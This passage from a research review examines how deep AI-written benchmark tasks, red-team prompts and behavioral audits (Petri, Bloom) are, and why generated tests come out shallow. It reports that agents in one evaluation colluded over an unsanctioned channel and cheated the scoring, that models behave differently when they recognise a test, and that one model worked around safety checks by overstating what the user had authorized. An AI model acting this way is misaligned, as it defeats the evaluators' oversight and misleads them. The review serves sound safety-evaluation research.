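| TMax | AI | 94 of 100 | 100% | 58 |
| SETA | AI | 91 of 100 | 98% | 25 |
| FACET | AI | 53 of 210 | 92% | 204 |
| RST | AI | 58 of 200 | 79% | 119 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | People | 37 of 39 | 89% | 44 |
| TerminalWorld-Verified | Adapted from recordings of real terminal work, with human review | 68 of 85 | 90% | 11 |

Overall, 6 percent of the solved AI-written tasks and 10 percent of the others had a turn depth of 5 or more, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI-written tasks had longer reference solutions, with a median of 68 lines compared with 17. Line count is closer than turn depth to the usual count of steps, although a solution may be longer than necessary, and the count includes each line of any file it writes. The AI-written tasks therefore don't seem to require fewer operations, but they rarely require the agent to react to what it finds.

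The comparison is less certain because the unsolved tasks, which make up 51 percent of the AI-written tasks and 15 percent of the others, have no measured turn depth. Depending on how many of them are deep, the share of tasks with a turn depth of 5 or more could be anywhere from 3 to 54 percent for the AI-written tasks and from 9 to 24 percent for the others. Many of the unsolved tasks may well have high turn depth, since among the solved human-curated tasks, other models did worse on those with greater turn depth, even after the researchers controlled for solution length.

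The audit also shows that the number of turns an agent takes is a poor measure of depth. TMax's reported average was 16.3 turns per task, but at least half of its solved tasks needed only one. Of all the solved tasks that took a model 6 to 10 turns with no turn limit, more than half could be done in one turn.

Difficulty labels assigned by a model are also a poor guide to how hard a task is. In the audited datasets, labels set during generation barely correlated with models' pass rates (−0.07 to −0.11), while ratings by Terminal-Bench's human authors correlated moderately (−0.46). *Toward Trustworthy Difficulty Assessments* (2025) describes an extreme case in which GPT-4o wrote 385 programming problems meant to be hard, then labeled 384 of them "medium".

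### Long tasks from chains of short ones

Some newer systems set out to make tasks longer. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSynth*, generated more than 6,000 desktop computer tasks as follows:

1. GPT-4.1 looks at the desktop and suggests a simple task for an imaginary user.
2. An agent attempts the task in at most ten steps, and a model checks the result. If the agent completed only part of it, a model rewrites the task to match what the agent did.
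3. GPT-4.1 suggests a follow-up task that starts from the new state of the desktop, and the process repeats.
4. A model summarizes the first one to six subtasks as a single instruction.

Tasks with one subtask take about five steps on average, and those with six take about 45. For comparison, the researchers asked the model to write long tasks directly and kept only those the agent could complete. An agent based on GPT-5.1 then attempted the tasks from both methods.

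| Method | Length | Survived checking | Solved by the GPT-5.1 agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written directly | 5–10 steps (target) | 64% | 60% |
| Written directly | 10–20 steps (target) | 33% | 51% |
| Written directly | 20–30 steps (target) | 11% | 48% |
| Chained | 1 subtask | 65% | 62% |
| Chained | 3 subtasks | 57% | 20% |
| Chained | 6 subtasks | 52% | 14% |

When the model wrote tasks directly, most of the long ones failed the check, so most of the remaining tasks were short. The few long ones that passed were not much harder than the short ones. Chaining subtasks largely avoided this problem. About 80 percent of the chains that got through the first subtask also got through the next five, probably in part because the model learned which suggestions had failed and made simpler ones.

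The solve rate fell as chains grew longer, but by less than the number of steps would suggest. An agent that completes 62 percent of five-step tasks and is equally reliable at every step would complete about 1.4 percent of 45-step tasks, a tenth of the actual rate. One possible reason is that some tasks have a shorter solution than the recorded one. The 45 steps are the length of the recorded solution, including any wasted clicks by the generating agent, rather than the minimum number needed.

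Newer generators made only a small difference. When GPT-5.1 rather than GPT-4.1 wrote the tasks, the same agent solved 56 percent of the shortest and 12 percent of the longest.

### Working backward from a finished run

Other systems first carry out a long sequence of actions and then write a task that requires the same result. In *ToolSpace* (2026), a model receives a chain of tool calls and the changes they made, and writes a request that mentions neither the tools nor their order. The system keeps the task only if the original chain passes all the checks when rerun. *StateForge* (2026) describes a similar method, which defines the goal as the difference between the first and last states.

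A goal defined this way can take fewer steps to reach than the original run took. Suppose the run has seven steps: order, payment, shipment, lamp return, lamp refund, kettle return and kettle refund. The resulting goal is an order with both items refunded. An agent can reach it in six steps by returning both items and then requesting one refund for both. *ToolSpace* reduces the risk of such shortcuts by also checking some of the states along the way.

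*Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks* (2026) describes RST, a system that lengthens tasks over several rounds by using each accepted task as the starting point for new ones. RST's tasks were the deepest AI-written tasks in the audit, but 79 percent of those the model solved had a turn depth of 3 or less. Repeated extension therefore often added work without requiring the agent to read and react.

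### Carrying out each part before writing the next

Huang, Hua and colleagues designed a generator to avoid this problem. An AI agent explores a real software system, chooses a goal and divides it into three to six segments. For each segment, it writes the instruction, carries it out, and only then writes the reference solution and the checks. Each segment must contain a step where the usual approach fails for a reason that becomes clear only when it is run, such as an unexpected default setting in an old version of a program. The next segment must use the result of that step.

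The agent produced 105 acceptable tasks from 136 software systems, an acceptance rate of 77 percent, and each accepted task cost about $1.08. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 54 of them, including 44 with a turn depth of at least 40. In all 35 software systems where the researchers could compare the new task with an existing one, the new task had the greater turn depth. Of those 35 existing tasks, 26 needed only one turn. Because both tasks in each pair used the same software, these results show that a language model can write much deeper tasks when its procedure requires them.

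Dividing the tasks into segments accounts for little of this depth. When the researchers combined the segments of each of 25 tasks into a single instruction, turn depth stayed the same or rose in 68 percent of the tasks. The segments also usually depended on one another. When the researchers removed the difficult step from one segment's solution, the next segment failed in 84 percent of cases.

Six models attempted the new tasks, and none solved more than 47 percent. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed an average of 88 percent of the segments it reached, and GLM-5.3-Flash passed 74 percent. At those rates, Claude Sonnet 5.5 would complete 68 percent of three-segment tasks and 46 percent of six-segment tasks, while GLM-5.3-Flash would complete 41 and 16 percent. Their measured rates on six-segment tasks were 47 and 16 percent.

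## Red-team prompts and behavioral audits written by language models

Red-team prompts and behavioral audits test for things a model shouldn't do, such as encouraging a user's delusions or sabotaging its own work, whereas benchmark tasks measure what it can do. Language models have written such prompts and audits since 2022. The early ones were mostly single questions. Current ones are conversations or simulated tasks, usually limited to 5 to 30 turns, but some known failures took far longer than that to appear.

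### Single questions in 2022

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) used one model to write questions for a chatbot and another program to flag offensive answers. The simplest version wrote half a million questions, and 3.7 percent of them drew an offensive answer. The researchers then trained the question writer to provoke more of these answers. One trained version succeeded more than 40 percent of the time, but 78 percent of its questions contained the word "invisible", as in "If you were invisible, what would you do?" Training made the questions more effective and much less varied, but it couldn't reduce the number of steps in each test, because each was already a single question.

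The same researchers also had the two models hold longer conversations. Offensive replies early in a conversation made later ones more likely. This was early evidence that a chatbot's behavior can depend on the preceding turns.

Later that year, in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Perez, Ringer and colleagues used language models to write 154 sets of test questions. Most were yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions, so they too took one step each. They still led to the important finding that larger models more often repeated users' stated opinions back to them.

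### How a current audit runs

The auditing tool Petri dates from 2025 and is now in its third version. Mitchell (2026) reported in May, in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, that Meridian Labs, an independent nonprofit, has taken over its development. An audit starts with an instruction called a *seed*. In an example from Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts*, the seed tells the auditor to play a user who doesn't realize they are near the start of a manic episode, and to see whether the target model will support irrational or destructive plans. The target never sees the seed. The conversation continues until the auditor ends it or reaches the turn limit, and a judge model then scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on many dimensions. Some of these concern the audit itself, such as whether the conversation got stuck in a loop.

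People still write many of the seed scenarios. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an outside summary of Anthropic's method, the company runs 2,300 sessions per model from about 1,150 handwritten scenarios. A person chooses the situation in these audits and a language model decides how to reach it, so either could be the reason an audit stays shallow.

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a companion tool to Petri that leaves more of the work to models. A researcher describes one behavior, and the tool then runs in four stages. A model works out how the behavior might show itself, then writes scenarios, each with a setting, a user and background instructions for the target. An agent acts out the scenarios with the target, playing the user and simulating any tools, and a judge scores the results. Petri is meant for exploring what a model might do, while Bloom is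 meant for measuring how often it does one particular thing. Anthropic's announcement that Petri 3.0 would include Bloom listed the change under "Depth", which referred to closer study of a chosen behavior, not to the number of steps.

### A turn limit is the designer's choice

The table shows the limits or lengths set for some of these audits. In Bloom's original version, one turn is a user message and the target's reply. In a simulated task without a user, the auditor supplies tool results instead.

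| Audit | Turns |
|---|---|
| Petri, default limit | 30 |
| Bloom, current default limit | 15 |
| Bloom's published test of sabotage on instruction | 15 |
| Bloom's published test of encouraging delusions | 5 |
| Bloom's published test of resisting shutdown | 5 |
| Bloom's published test of favoring its own work | 1 |

These numbers are limits that people set in advance, so they don't measure how long a language model would continue without one. With a limit of 30 turns, an auditor that would have continued for 200 stops at the same point as one that had nothing left to try at turn 30. A later section covers statistical methods for conversations cut off by a limit.

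Users can change both defaults. Meridian Labs' *Running Audits* describes the limit as one of two main ways to control cost. The auditor rereads the full history on every turn, so the total amount it reads grows faster than the conversation. If every turn adds the same amount of text, the auditor reads 1 + 2 + ... + 30 = 465 turns' worth of text in a 30-turn audit and 45,150 in a 300-turn audit, almost 100 times as much. Petri can reduce this by condensing the history when it grows too long, but the auditor then loses some detail.

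Thirty turns would be enough to reach the double refund in the online order. Suppose the target model runs the shop's customer service. Each of the seven events takes two auditor turns, one to send the customer's request and one to make up the result of the target's tool call, for a total of 14. If the target also looks up the order before each action, the total is 21, which exceeds Bloom's default limit.

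An audit can also use up its turns without going deeper, because Petri's limit applies to the auditor's turns and the auditor can roll back the conversation. Suppose the auditor talks to the target for 12 turns, then twice returns to turn 6 and continues for nine more. It has used all 30 turns, but no version of the conversation is longer than 15. Rolling back still helps the auditor reach deep states, just as saving progress helps fuzzers, because it keeps the six turns that worked. The abandoned branches also stay in the auditor's context, though not in the target's.

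Whether the auditor knows how many turns it has left may matter too. In version 3.0.4, Meridian Labs added a counter that shows the auditor which turn it is on. The counter is off by default in Petri and on by default in the current version of Bloom. Without the counter, an auditor may not know that turn 30 is the last, so it can't plan to make the decisive request on turn 25.

### When the auditor stops early

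Conversations that an auditor ends before the limit would be the clearest evidence of its own preference. Gupta and colleagues tested whether Claude Sonnet 4 favored its own work when judging several options, and allowed up to 25 turns. In 45 percent of these runs, the auditor ended the conversation early because it prematurely declared that the behavior had appeared.

This is weak evidence of a preference for shallow states. The auditor was instructed to stop once it thought it had demonstrated the behavior, and a model can show this bias in a single choice, so there was little reason to go on. But the figure does reveal a risk for other behaviors, because an auditor that stops too early, on turn 4, will miss what the target would have done on turn 20.

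Longer conversations didn't do much more to elicit this behavior. In one experiment, the measured rate leveled off after two turns. In another, with four Claude models and limits of 1, 2, 5 and 10 turns, the rate tended to fall as conversations became longer, because a model that had favored itself at first could later take it back. A longer test can show better behavior as well as worse. The ranking of the four models changed only moderately with the limit, but four models are too few to support a firm conclusion.

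Some behaviors can't appear in one turn. Gupta and colleagues gave a model instructions that made it peppier as a conversation went on. Four models then ran the same scenarios as auditors. The peppy model scored about six points higher than an ordinary one on the ten-point scale with three of the auditors, but only one point higher with GPT-5. The paper doesn't explain why, but the result shows that auditors using the same scenarios can differ greatly in how well they bring out a behavior that builds over several turns.

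### Variety among scenarios

Bloom has a setting for how varied its scenarios are. At 0.2, a set of 50 tests consists of ten distinct scenarios and four slightly altered versions of each, written by the model. A judge model's ratings of variety rose with the setting, so it works roughly as intended. The current version, described in Meridian Labs' manual *Petri Bloom*, replaces the setting with named variations. A researcher might ask for five scenarios, each in its original form, with an unimportant detail changed, and with a more emotional user, which gives 15 tests.

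The choice of model also affects the scenarios. When Gupta and colleagues asked for 100 questions to test for political bias, Claude and Grok mostly asked for opinions, while GPT-5 and Kimi K2 mostly asked about policy. No version they tried wrote many questions about culture. They conclude that current models need help to write varied and interesting tests.

Like the earlier results on benchmark tasks, these results concern breadth. All 100 political questions took one turn, whatever their subject. A named variation changes the user's mood or some other circumstance, but it includes no instruction to lengthen the conversation. The tool accepts custom variations, so a researcher who wanted variety in depth could add that instruction.

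### Opportunities placed later in the conversation

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) includes an unintended experiment on depth. Its developers wanted to make audits more realistic, because models often notice that they are being tested and may then behave better. They rewrote the seeds, partly to make opportunities for bad behavior subtler and have them come later. They also added a model that checks each of the auditor's actions and sends back any that seem implausible for rewriting. They tried both changes on ten target models with two auditors. Together, the changes reduced the rate at which Claude models voiced suspicion of a test by a median of 47.3 percent.

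Several targets also took less drastic action on their own initiative. But when the developers read the transcripts, they found that some targets had missed or ignored the opportunity, which now came later and was surrounded by ordinary material.

Suppose a model takes half of the opportunities to misbehave that it notices. If it notices all of them, it misbehaves in 50 percent of audits. If the opportunities come later and are subtler, so that it notices only 60 percent of them, the rate falls to 30 percent, although the model is no safer. To compare early and late opportunities fairly, the researchers would have to calculate the rate only among targets that noticed the opportunity. They would also have to move the opportunity without making it subtler, since Petri's rewritten seeds did both.

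### Failures that take several turns

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split the instructions from ordinary test questions into pieces. A simulated user then revealed at most one piece per turn. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, average performance was 39 percent lower than when the model got the full instruction at once.

The researchers also put all the pieces into a single message. The models then did about 95 percent as well as with the original instruction, so splitting it had removed little information. They did worse because they received the information over several turns. They tended to guess at missing details, propose a solution too soon and keep it after the user had corrected the guess.

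In a smaller experiment, splitting an instruction into just two pieces was enough to cause much of the drop. A five-turn audit is therefore more than long enough to detect this failure, which single-question tests miss. The method also shows that existing one-step tests are easy to convert into multi-step ones, and that doing so can change the result.

In *Helping people when they need it most*, a statement from August 2025, OpenAI said that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but after many messages over a long period, it might give an answer that violates the safeguards.

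This is a company's account of its own product, so it is credible as an admission, but it gives no rates or message counts. It also doesn't show whether the amount of text alone weakens the safeguards or whether the user and the chatbot gradually settle into a pattern that no short conversation would produce. As with the 60-turn chat described earlier, a tester would have to reproduce the content of the conversation only in the second case.

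### Drift in long runs

Researchers call a model's gradual departure from its instructions or goal *drift*. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two chatbots talk to each other and checked whether they still followed their original instructions. GPT-3.5 and a version of Llama 2 drifted significantly within eight rounds. An audit with 15 turns could have found this drift, but one with five might have missed much of it.

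Later models kept to their goals for longer. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) gave agents a goal in a simulated trading job and then pressured them to pursue something else. All the agents drifted to some extent. The best one, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, in the hardest setting. Agents drifted more as they became more inclined to continue the patterns in their own history.

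Backlund and Petersson (2025) ran agents even longer in *Vending-Bench*, where a model manages a simulated vending machine by ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. A run can use more than 20 million tokens. None of these tasks is hard, but every model they tested failed in some runs. Typically, the agent misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order, and it rarely recovered. The failures weren't clearly related to when the model's working memory filled up, so length alone doesn't explain them. A more likely cause is a small mistake that the agent then built on, and a long run offers more chances to make one.

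The 2025 results no longer describe the best models. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the trading experiment with newer models and found that they mostly kept to their goal, even under pressure. Drift may still occur, but it is harder to find. If a model goes wrong once in 1,000 steps on average, a 30-step audit has a 3 percent chance of catching a failure, and a 3,000-step audit has a 95 percent chance. This example assumes that the risk per step is constant, so failures are rare but don't take many steps to reach. A short audit would still usually miss them.

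### Many steps by many agents

An incident in July 2026 involved far more steps than any of these experiments. During an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation with large numbers of agents, some of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, investigated with Redwood Research, a safety research group. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, each supposedly isolated in its own environment, had communicated through an unsanctioned channel. Within four hours, agents had developed a general way to cheat on the evaluation. They then coordinated efforts over several days to get the scoring system to accept the results.

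The behavior was deep for the group of agents as a whole, because each new attempt could build on what other agents had found, but it may have been shallow for a single agent. An agent that arrived on the third day could read what the others had written and join in after a few steps. A standard audit, with one target and 30 turns, cannot reproduce three days of work by a thousand other agents, so the auditor has to invent that work, for example by writing a message board full of earlier posts. Petri 2.0 includes seeds about collusion among several agents, so such a test is possible, but its realism depends on the invented posts.

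### Invented histories

An auditor can invent a history by saying in the background instructions that something has already happened, making up a tool result that shows it, or writing some of the target's earlier replies. The third option is off by default in both Petri and Bloom. Meridian Labs explains that many of the latest models no longer allow it. Anthropic can still use it on its own models, and *Automated Behavioral Audit* lists it among the auditor's abilities.

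With such a history, the auditor could test the double refund in two or three turns instead of 14, but the target might not behave as it does after a real history.

In principle, an auditor could recreate the state a model reaches late in a conversation by supplying the earlier turns as text. A language model normally receives the conversation as text each time it replies and keeps no other record of it. Given the exact text of a real 200-turn conversation, its next reply would have the same probabilities as in the original. There are exceptions, such as products that store memories separately or leave the model's earlier private reasoning out of the saved text. The main difficulty is that an auditor doesn't have the real text, so it has to write 200 turns that resemble what this particular target would have said and done.

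Models can often tell an audit from real use. Anthropic had a judge compare audit transcripts with transcripts from real use and measured how often it picked the audit as the real one. If the two were indistinguishable, it would do so half the time. In scenarios that tempt a coding agent to cheat, the judge picked Petri's audits 4.6 percent of the time, and 32.8 percent when the auditor could use real background instructions, tools and code. In very dramatic scenarios, the scenario itself became the main sign of an audit, so making the instructions, tools and code more realistic couldn't help much.

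A newer add-on runs the target inside the software that a coding agent really uses. Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* explains that the instructions and tools are then real, but the auditor still makes up most of the tool results. If the target asks to see a file, the auditor has to invent its contents. If the target asks for the same file 20 turns later, the auditor has to give the same contents, updated with any changes the target has made since.

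This gets harder with every turn. Suppose each turn has a 3 percent chance of containing something that gives the test away. The chance that the target has seen at least one such clue is then

$$P = 1 - 0.97^{\,n}$$

after $n$ turns, or 14 percent after five turns, 37 percent after 15 and 60 percent after 30. A deep simulated conversation is therefore more likely to be a spoiled one. An invented history avoids some of this risk by skipping turns, but it also gives the target a lot of made-up text to examine at once.

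Some evidence from a method that examines a model's internal activity suggests that recognizing a test often changes a target's behavior, though it doesn't always. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Anthropic found signs that awareness of a test had influenced a concrete choice in 43 percent of audits of Claude Mythos 5.2 and 36 percent of audits of Claude Opus 5.5. Cheema points out that these figures don't show in which direction the behavior changed, or by how much.

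Menon and colleagues come closest to directly comparing real and invented histories. New models that kept to their goal in the trading job when working from their own history often abandoned it when they continued from the history of a weaker agent that had already drifted. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted this drift.

This doesn't prove that the models reacted to the history not being their own, since only one of the two histories contained drift. Perhaps a model would continue to drift just as readily if it had started the drift itself. But if it hardly ever starts, the test puts it in a state it would almost never reach alone, and the result would be far too high as an estimate of how often a single agent drifts. The test is still useful for a company whose agents take over each other's work.

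A cleaner experiment would start from a real long run in which the model reached the state being tested. An auditor would then write its own version of the history, ending in the same situation, and the researchers would let the model continue many times from each version. If the model behaved the same way after both, auditors could test deep states without running all the steps that lead to them. The experiment would be most informative for states that take hundreds of steps to reach, where an invented history saves the most steps but also has the most room for error.

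### What recent system cards report

AI companies publish *system cards*, reports on the tests they ran before releasing a model. Anthropic's cards give separate results for single requests and for conversations, and the two don't always agree. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model gave harmful answers to single requests slightly more often than Claude Opus 5, mainly about illegal substances. In conversations, it improved on biological weapons but got worse on surveillance and influence operations.

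Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 includes a section on potential blind spots of the automated audit. The company also monitors how its own staff use the model, which can reveal behavior in longer and more realistic work. In less than 0.01 percent of the monitored replies, the model worked around safety checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized.

An audit might not find behavior this rare even if depth played no role. With 2,300 sessions of 30 turns each, a target gives at most 69,000 replies, and at a rate of 0.01 percent, about seven would show the behavior. Seeds aimed at the behavior should produce more cases, but if it appears only late in long tasks, 30-turn audits could produce none. To show whether depth matters, the company would have to report how many steps each task had taken before the behavior appeared, not just the overall rate.

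Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that some misbehavior may appear only in particular contexts and may be harder to find, and more harmful, than the company expects. A long history is one such context, but an audit can set up others on the first turn, such as an unusual tool, a rare language or a certain kind of user.

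## Why a language model might write shallow tests

AI-written tests can be shallow for reasons that have little to do with the language model. The model usually runs inside a pipeline of other software that sets the prompts, limits the output length and filters the results. A bias that comes from the model's training, its tuning or its ability to follow a long chain of steps is a property of AI authorship and should appear in any tool that uses the model. If the bias comes from the pipeline, a person's tests would also come out shallow after going through the same filters. The program under test also contributes, because a deep state takes work to set up no matter who writes the test.

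### Short tests in the training data

Language models learn to write tests from those that people have written, and most of these are short. *Automated Unit Test Improvement using Large Language Models at Meta* (Alshahwan, Chheda and colleagues, 2024) calls the models "fashion followers". The paper's tool, TestGen-LLM, added tests to existing collections at Meta in 2023, and engineers liked how closely the new tests matched the naming, comments and structure of the old ones. A model that copies these features may also copy the short length of existing tests.

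The length does match in real projects. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) examined 114,134 pull requests (proposed sets of changes) from 391 Java projects and compared tests that agents had helped write with other tests from the same project.

| Typical new test | With an agent | No agent detected |
|---|---|---|
| Length in lines | 12.1 | 12.5 |
| Rounds of calls followed by checks | 2.24 | 2.19 |
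| Methods the test is aimed at | 1.48 | 1.48 |

The number of rounds is a closer measure of depth than the number of lines. A test that checks the first refund, returns the kettle and then checks the second refund has two rounds. But a single round can contain one call or ten. The researchers also compared rounds and methods only among tests of equal length.

A model that only imitates human-written tests should write tests about as shallow as people's. Imitation could therefore explain why AI-written tests look shallow compared with the full set of reachable states, but not why they would look shallower than a programmer's.

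The model may also be copying the tests in front of it rather than those in its training data. Milanese and colleagues found that the structure of tests varied more between projects than between the two groups. This fits the explanation, although the developers who direct agents and review their work could be enforcing each project's habits. To check whether the model copies existing tests, a researcher could give it the online shop's code with no tests, with short tests or with long scenarios. If the new tests are long only when the examples are, the model is copying the examples, but if they stay short even beside long scenarios, the habit comes from training or tuning.

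### Tuning that rewards typical answers

Tuning could exaggerate a habit that a model has picked up from its training data. Developers usually tune a model on human ratings after it has learned from a large body of text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters prefer familiar text even when it is no better, a tendency they call *typicality bias*. In simplified notation, their model of the rating $R$ that an answer $y$ receives is

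$$R(y) = U(y) + \alpha \log p(y) + \text{noise}$$

Here $U$ is how useful the answer really is, and $p$ is the probability that the untuned model would give it. If $\alpha$ is above zero, typical answers get extra credit. The researchers estimated $\alpha$ from 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct, and got 0.57 with one untuned model and 0.65 with another.

Tuning raises the rating but also penalizes the model for moving away from its untuned version, with a strength $\beta$. Among equally useful answers, the ideal tuned model chooses each with probability

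$$q(y) \propto p(y)^{\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

Suppose an untuned model can write three equally useful tests, which take 3, 8 and 20 steps. It writes them 70, 25 and 5 percent of the time, respectively. If $\gamma$ is 2, tuning squares these probabilities and rescales them to about 88, 11 and 0.5 percent. The mean length drops from 5.1 steps to 3.6, although no rater objected to long tests.

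The experiments covered creative writing, dialogue, question answering and synthetic data, but not software tests. The estimate of $\alpha$ also uses the average likelihood per token, so it measures how conventional the wording is, not how short the answer is. A 20-step test made of stock phrases could count as very typical. Agents' tests also don't look narrow in every respect. *Beyond Test Presence* found more variety in their boundary checks than in people's.

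Other researchers doubt that narrowing is universal or that raters cause it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that some models are too varied rather than too uniform, depending on the data. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that models asked to choose evenly among several options picked the same one more than 94 percent of the time, and traces this to the stage that teaches models to follow instructions. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Hamilton and Mimno that traced one model's frequent use of lighthouses and characters called Elias to 3,053 stories in its tuning data. A few thousand short sample tests in the tuning data could similarly lead a model to write short tests.

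Researchers could separate these explanations by measuring the depth of one model's tests before tuning, after training on sample answers, and again after training on ratings. A drop between the first two measurements would point to the samples, and a drop between the last two would point to the raters.

An easier experiment would use the prompting method from *Verbalized Sampling*. The user asks for several answers with their probabilities instead of one answer, and can ask for only answers with probabilities below 10 percent. In creative writing, this made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse. If the same request produced working 20-step tests, the model could write deep tests but normally didn't. If it produced more varied tests that were no deeper, typicality would be an unlikely cause.

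### Losing track of a long chain

To write a test of the second refund without running it, a model has to work out that the shop has already paid $60 and now owes $40. Each further event adds more to track.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) measured how well models carry out a plan, separately from how well they make one, by giving them the plan and all the knowledge they needed. Their accuracy per step still fell as the number of steps grew. They also made more mistakes when their context contained their own earlier mistakes, and larger models had the same problem. Reasoning before answering reduced this problem and let models carry out much longer tasks in one turn, so the problem may matter less for models that reason.

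The desktop tasks described earlier are consistent with this, because long tasks passed checking far more often when an agent carried out each part before the model suggested the next one.

A model might also be able to follow a long chain but rarely attempt one. Its unfiltered drafts would then contain few long tests, whereas a model that loses track would write long tests that go wrong in the later steps. Researchers could also show the model the shop's actual state after each step. If it then wrote deeper tests that worked, the obstacle was keeping track of that state.

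### The work of setting up a deep state

*YATE* (Konstantinou, Degiovanni and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a program that connects to the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. To create the program's payment object, a test has to supply two pieces of text, a true-or-false setting and two other objects. The code for those two objects is in other files, and one of the objects is defined only by a specification, so the model also has to find a class that implements it. A model that sees only the payment code will probably fail to create the payment object correctly, and it can't test any payment until it does.

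YATE looks up such code and shows it to the model when a test doesn't compile, meaning the computer can't translate it into a runnable program. With all its features, YATE covered an average of 52.3 percent of branches in six projects. Coverage fell to 37.2 percent when the researchers replaced the lookup with plain error messages, but only to 46.9 percent when they instead stopped telling the model which branches it had missed. Missing information about the set-up was therefore a bigger obstacle than missing information about untested branches.

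People have to do the same work, but they can put it in a helper function and reuse it. In the projects that Milanese and colleagues studied, 24.8 percent of tests from pull requests with no detectable agent called helpers, compared with 20.6 percent of tests from pull requests with a detectable agent. A helper can run many steps in one call, so equally long tests may differ in depth.

The model may also never come up with the deep case. A researcher could check this by supplying a helper that creates an order with any history in one call. If the model then tests the second refund, the set-up work was the obstacle, but if it uses the helper only to test first refunds, something else was.

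### Filters that keep only tests that run

Most pipelines discard tests that don't run, which can remove more of the long ones. Suppose a generator writes equally many tests of 1, 5, 10 and 20 steps, and each step is valid with probability 0.95, independently of the others. A test of $n$ steps survives with probability $0.95^n$.

| Steps | Share of drafts | Survive | Share of the tests kept |
|---|---|---|---|
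| 1 | 25% | 95% | 35% |
| 5 | 25% | 77% | 29% |
| 10 | 25% | 60% | 22% |
| 20 | 25% | 36% | 13% |

The mean length falls from 9.0 steps to 6.7, although the generator had no preference for short tests. Someone who saw only the surviving tests might wrongly conclude that it did.

The size of this effect depends on how reliable the model is. In the experiments by Shi and colleagues, the share of unusable tests ranged from 13.4 percent for GPT-5.4 to 65.3 percent for Qwen3-Coder-30B. If tests of the four lengths in the example failed at those overall rates, the surviving tests would average 8.2 steps for GPT-5.4 and 3.4 for Qwen3-Coder-30B. Bias from filtering should therefore shrink as models improve.

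Repairing failed tests can remove most of the bias or none of it, depending on the method.

| What happens to tests with an invalid step | Mean length of the tests kept |
|---|---|
| The filter discards them | 6.7 steps |
| Repair saves 80% of them, whatever their length | 8.7 steps |
| Repair cuts each test off just before its first invalid step | 6.6 steps |

Cutting tests short saves nearly all of them, but the resulting test suite is as shallow as if the pipeline had discarded every failing test. A study that reports only how many tests a repair method saves would not show this.

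YATE's repairs raised the share of passing tests from 50.5 to 90.2 percent when the model wrote tests for a whole class, a unit of code that groups related functions, or *methods*. Some of these repairs replace the expected value with the value the program returned. In the faulty shop, such a repair would change the expected second refund from $40 to $100. The test would still reach the deep state, but it would now pass despite the mistake.

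The calculation also changes if errors aren't independent. If every failure comes from something that affects short and long tests equally, such as a missing library, the mean stays at 9.0 steps. *BreakGuard* (2026) suggests that many failures are like this. Undefined names caused 62 percent of the compilation errors it analyzed, and undefined packages caused 22 percent. But a longer test may mention more names, so longer tests could still fail more often.

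Errors can also cluster in unfamiliar programs. Suppose the model gets every step right in the familiar half of the programs and 90 percent of steps right in the unfamiliar half, for the same 95 percent average. The surviving tests then average 7.7 steps, but 89 percent of the 20-step tests are for familiar programs. The collection looks fairly deep even though it has few deep tests of unfamiliar programs.

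A strict filter removes a test for a single mistake, so the tendency to make more mistakes after an earlier one does not change which tests it keeps. That tendency does make repair harder, because a test with five mistakes is harder to fix than a test with one.

TestGen-LLM is an early example of strict filtering. Alshahwan and colleagues tried it on 86 existing *test classes* (groups of related tests) for two Instagram features before Meta used it more widely.

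| Requirement, each added to the ones above | Share of test classes with at least one new test that met it |
|---|---|
| The test builds | 75% |
| It passes five times in a row | 57% |
| It covers a line that no existing test covers | 25% |

In later use, only about 4 percent of attempts produced a test that met all three requirements. The researchers don't break these figures down by length, so they show how much a filter can remove but not whether it removes long tests more often.

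TestGen-LLM also discarded failing tests that might have found a fault, because a failure could come from either a faulty program or a wrong expectation. A correct seven-step test of the double refund expects $40, receives $100 and fails, so the filter would remove it. A test of the first refund would pass, so it would not be removed for failing. If more of a program's faults lie in deep states, a filter like this removes correct deep tests more often than correct shallow ones, even if the model never makes a mistake.

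To measure a filter's effect, researchers would have to keep the rejected drafts and compare survival rates by length. If the drafts were already short before filtering, something earlier in the process made them short.

### Targets that count every line equally

Many tools target line coverage, which counts a line one step from the start the same as a line 20 steps away. If each surviving test covers one new line, then at the survival rates above, 100 steps written as one-step drafts cover 95 lines, while 100 steps written as five 20-step drafts cover about two. A generator optimized for coverage per unit of work would therefore start with the shallow lines.

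The tests TestGen-LLM contributed in its first large trial are consistent with this. Six of the 17 covered only one additional line, and the median was 2.5 lines. Many of the added cases were early exits or special values, such as null and an empty list, which often take only a step or two to reach. But people had already tested this code, so the remaining gaps may have been small.

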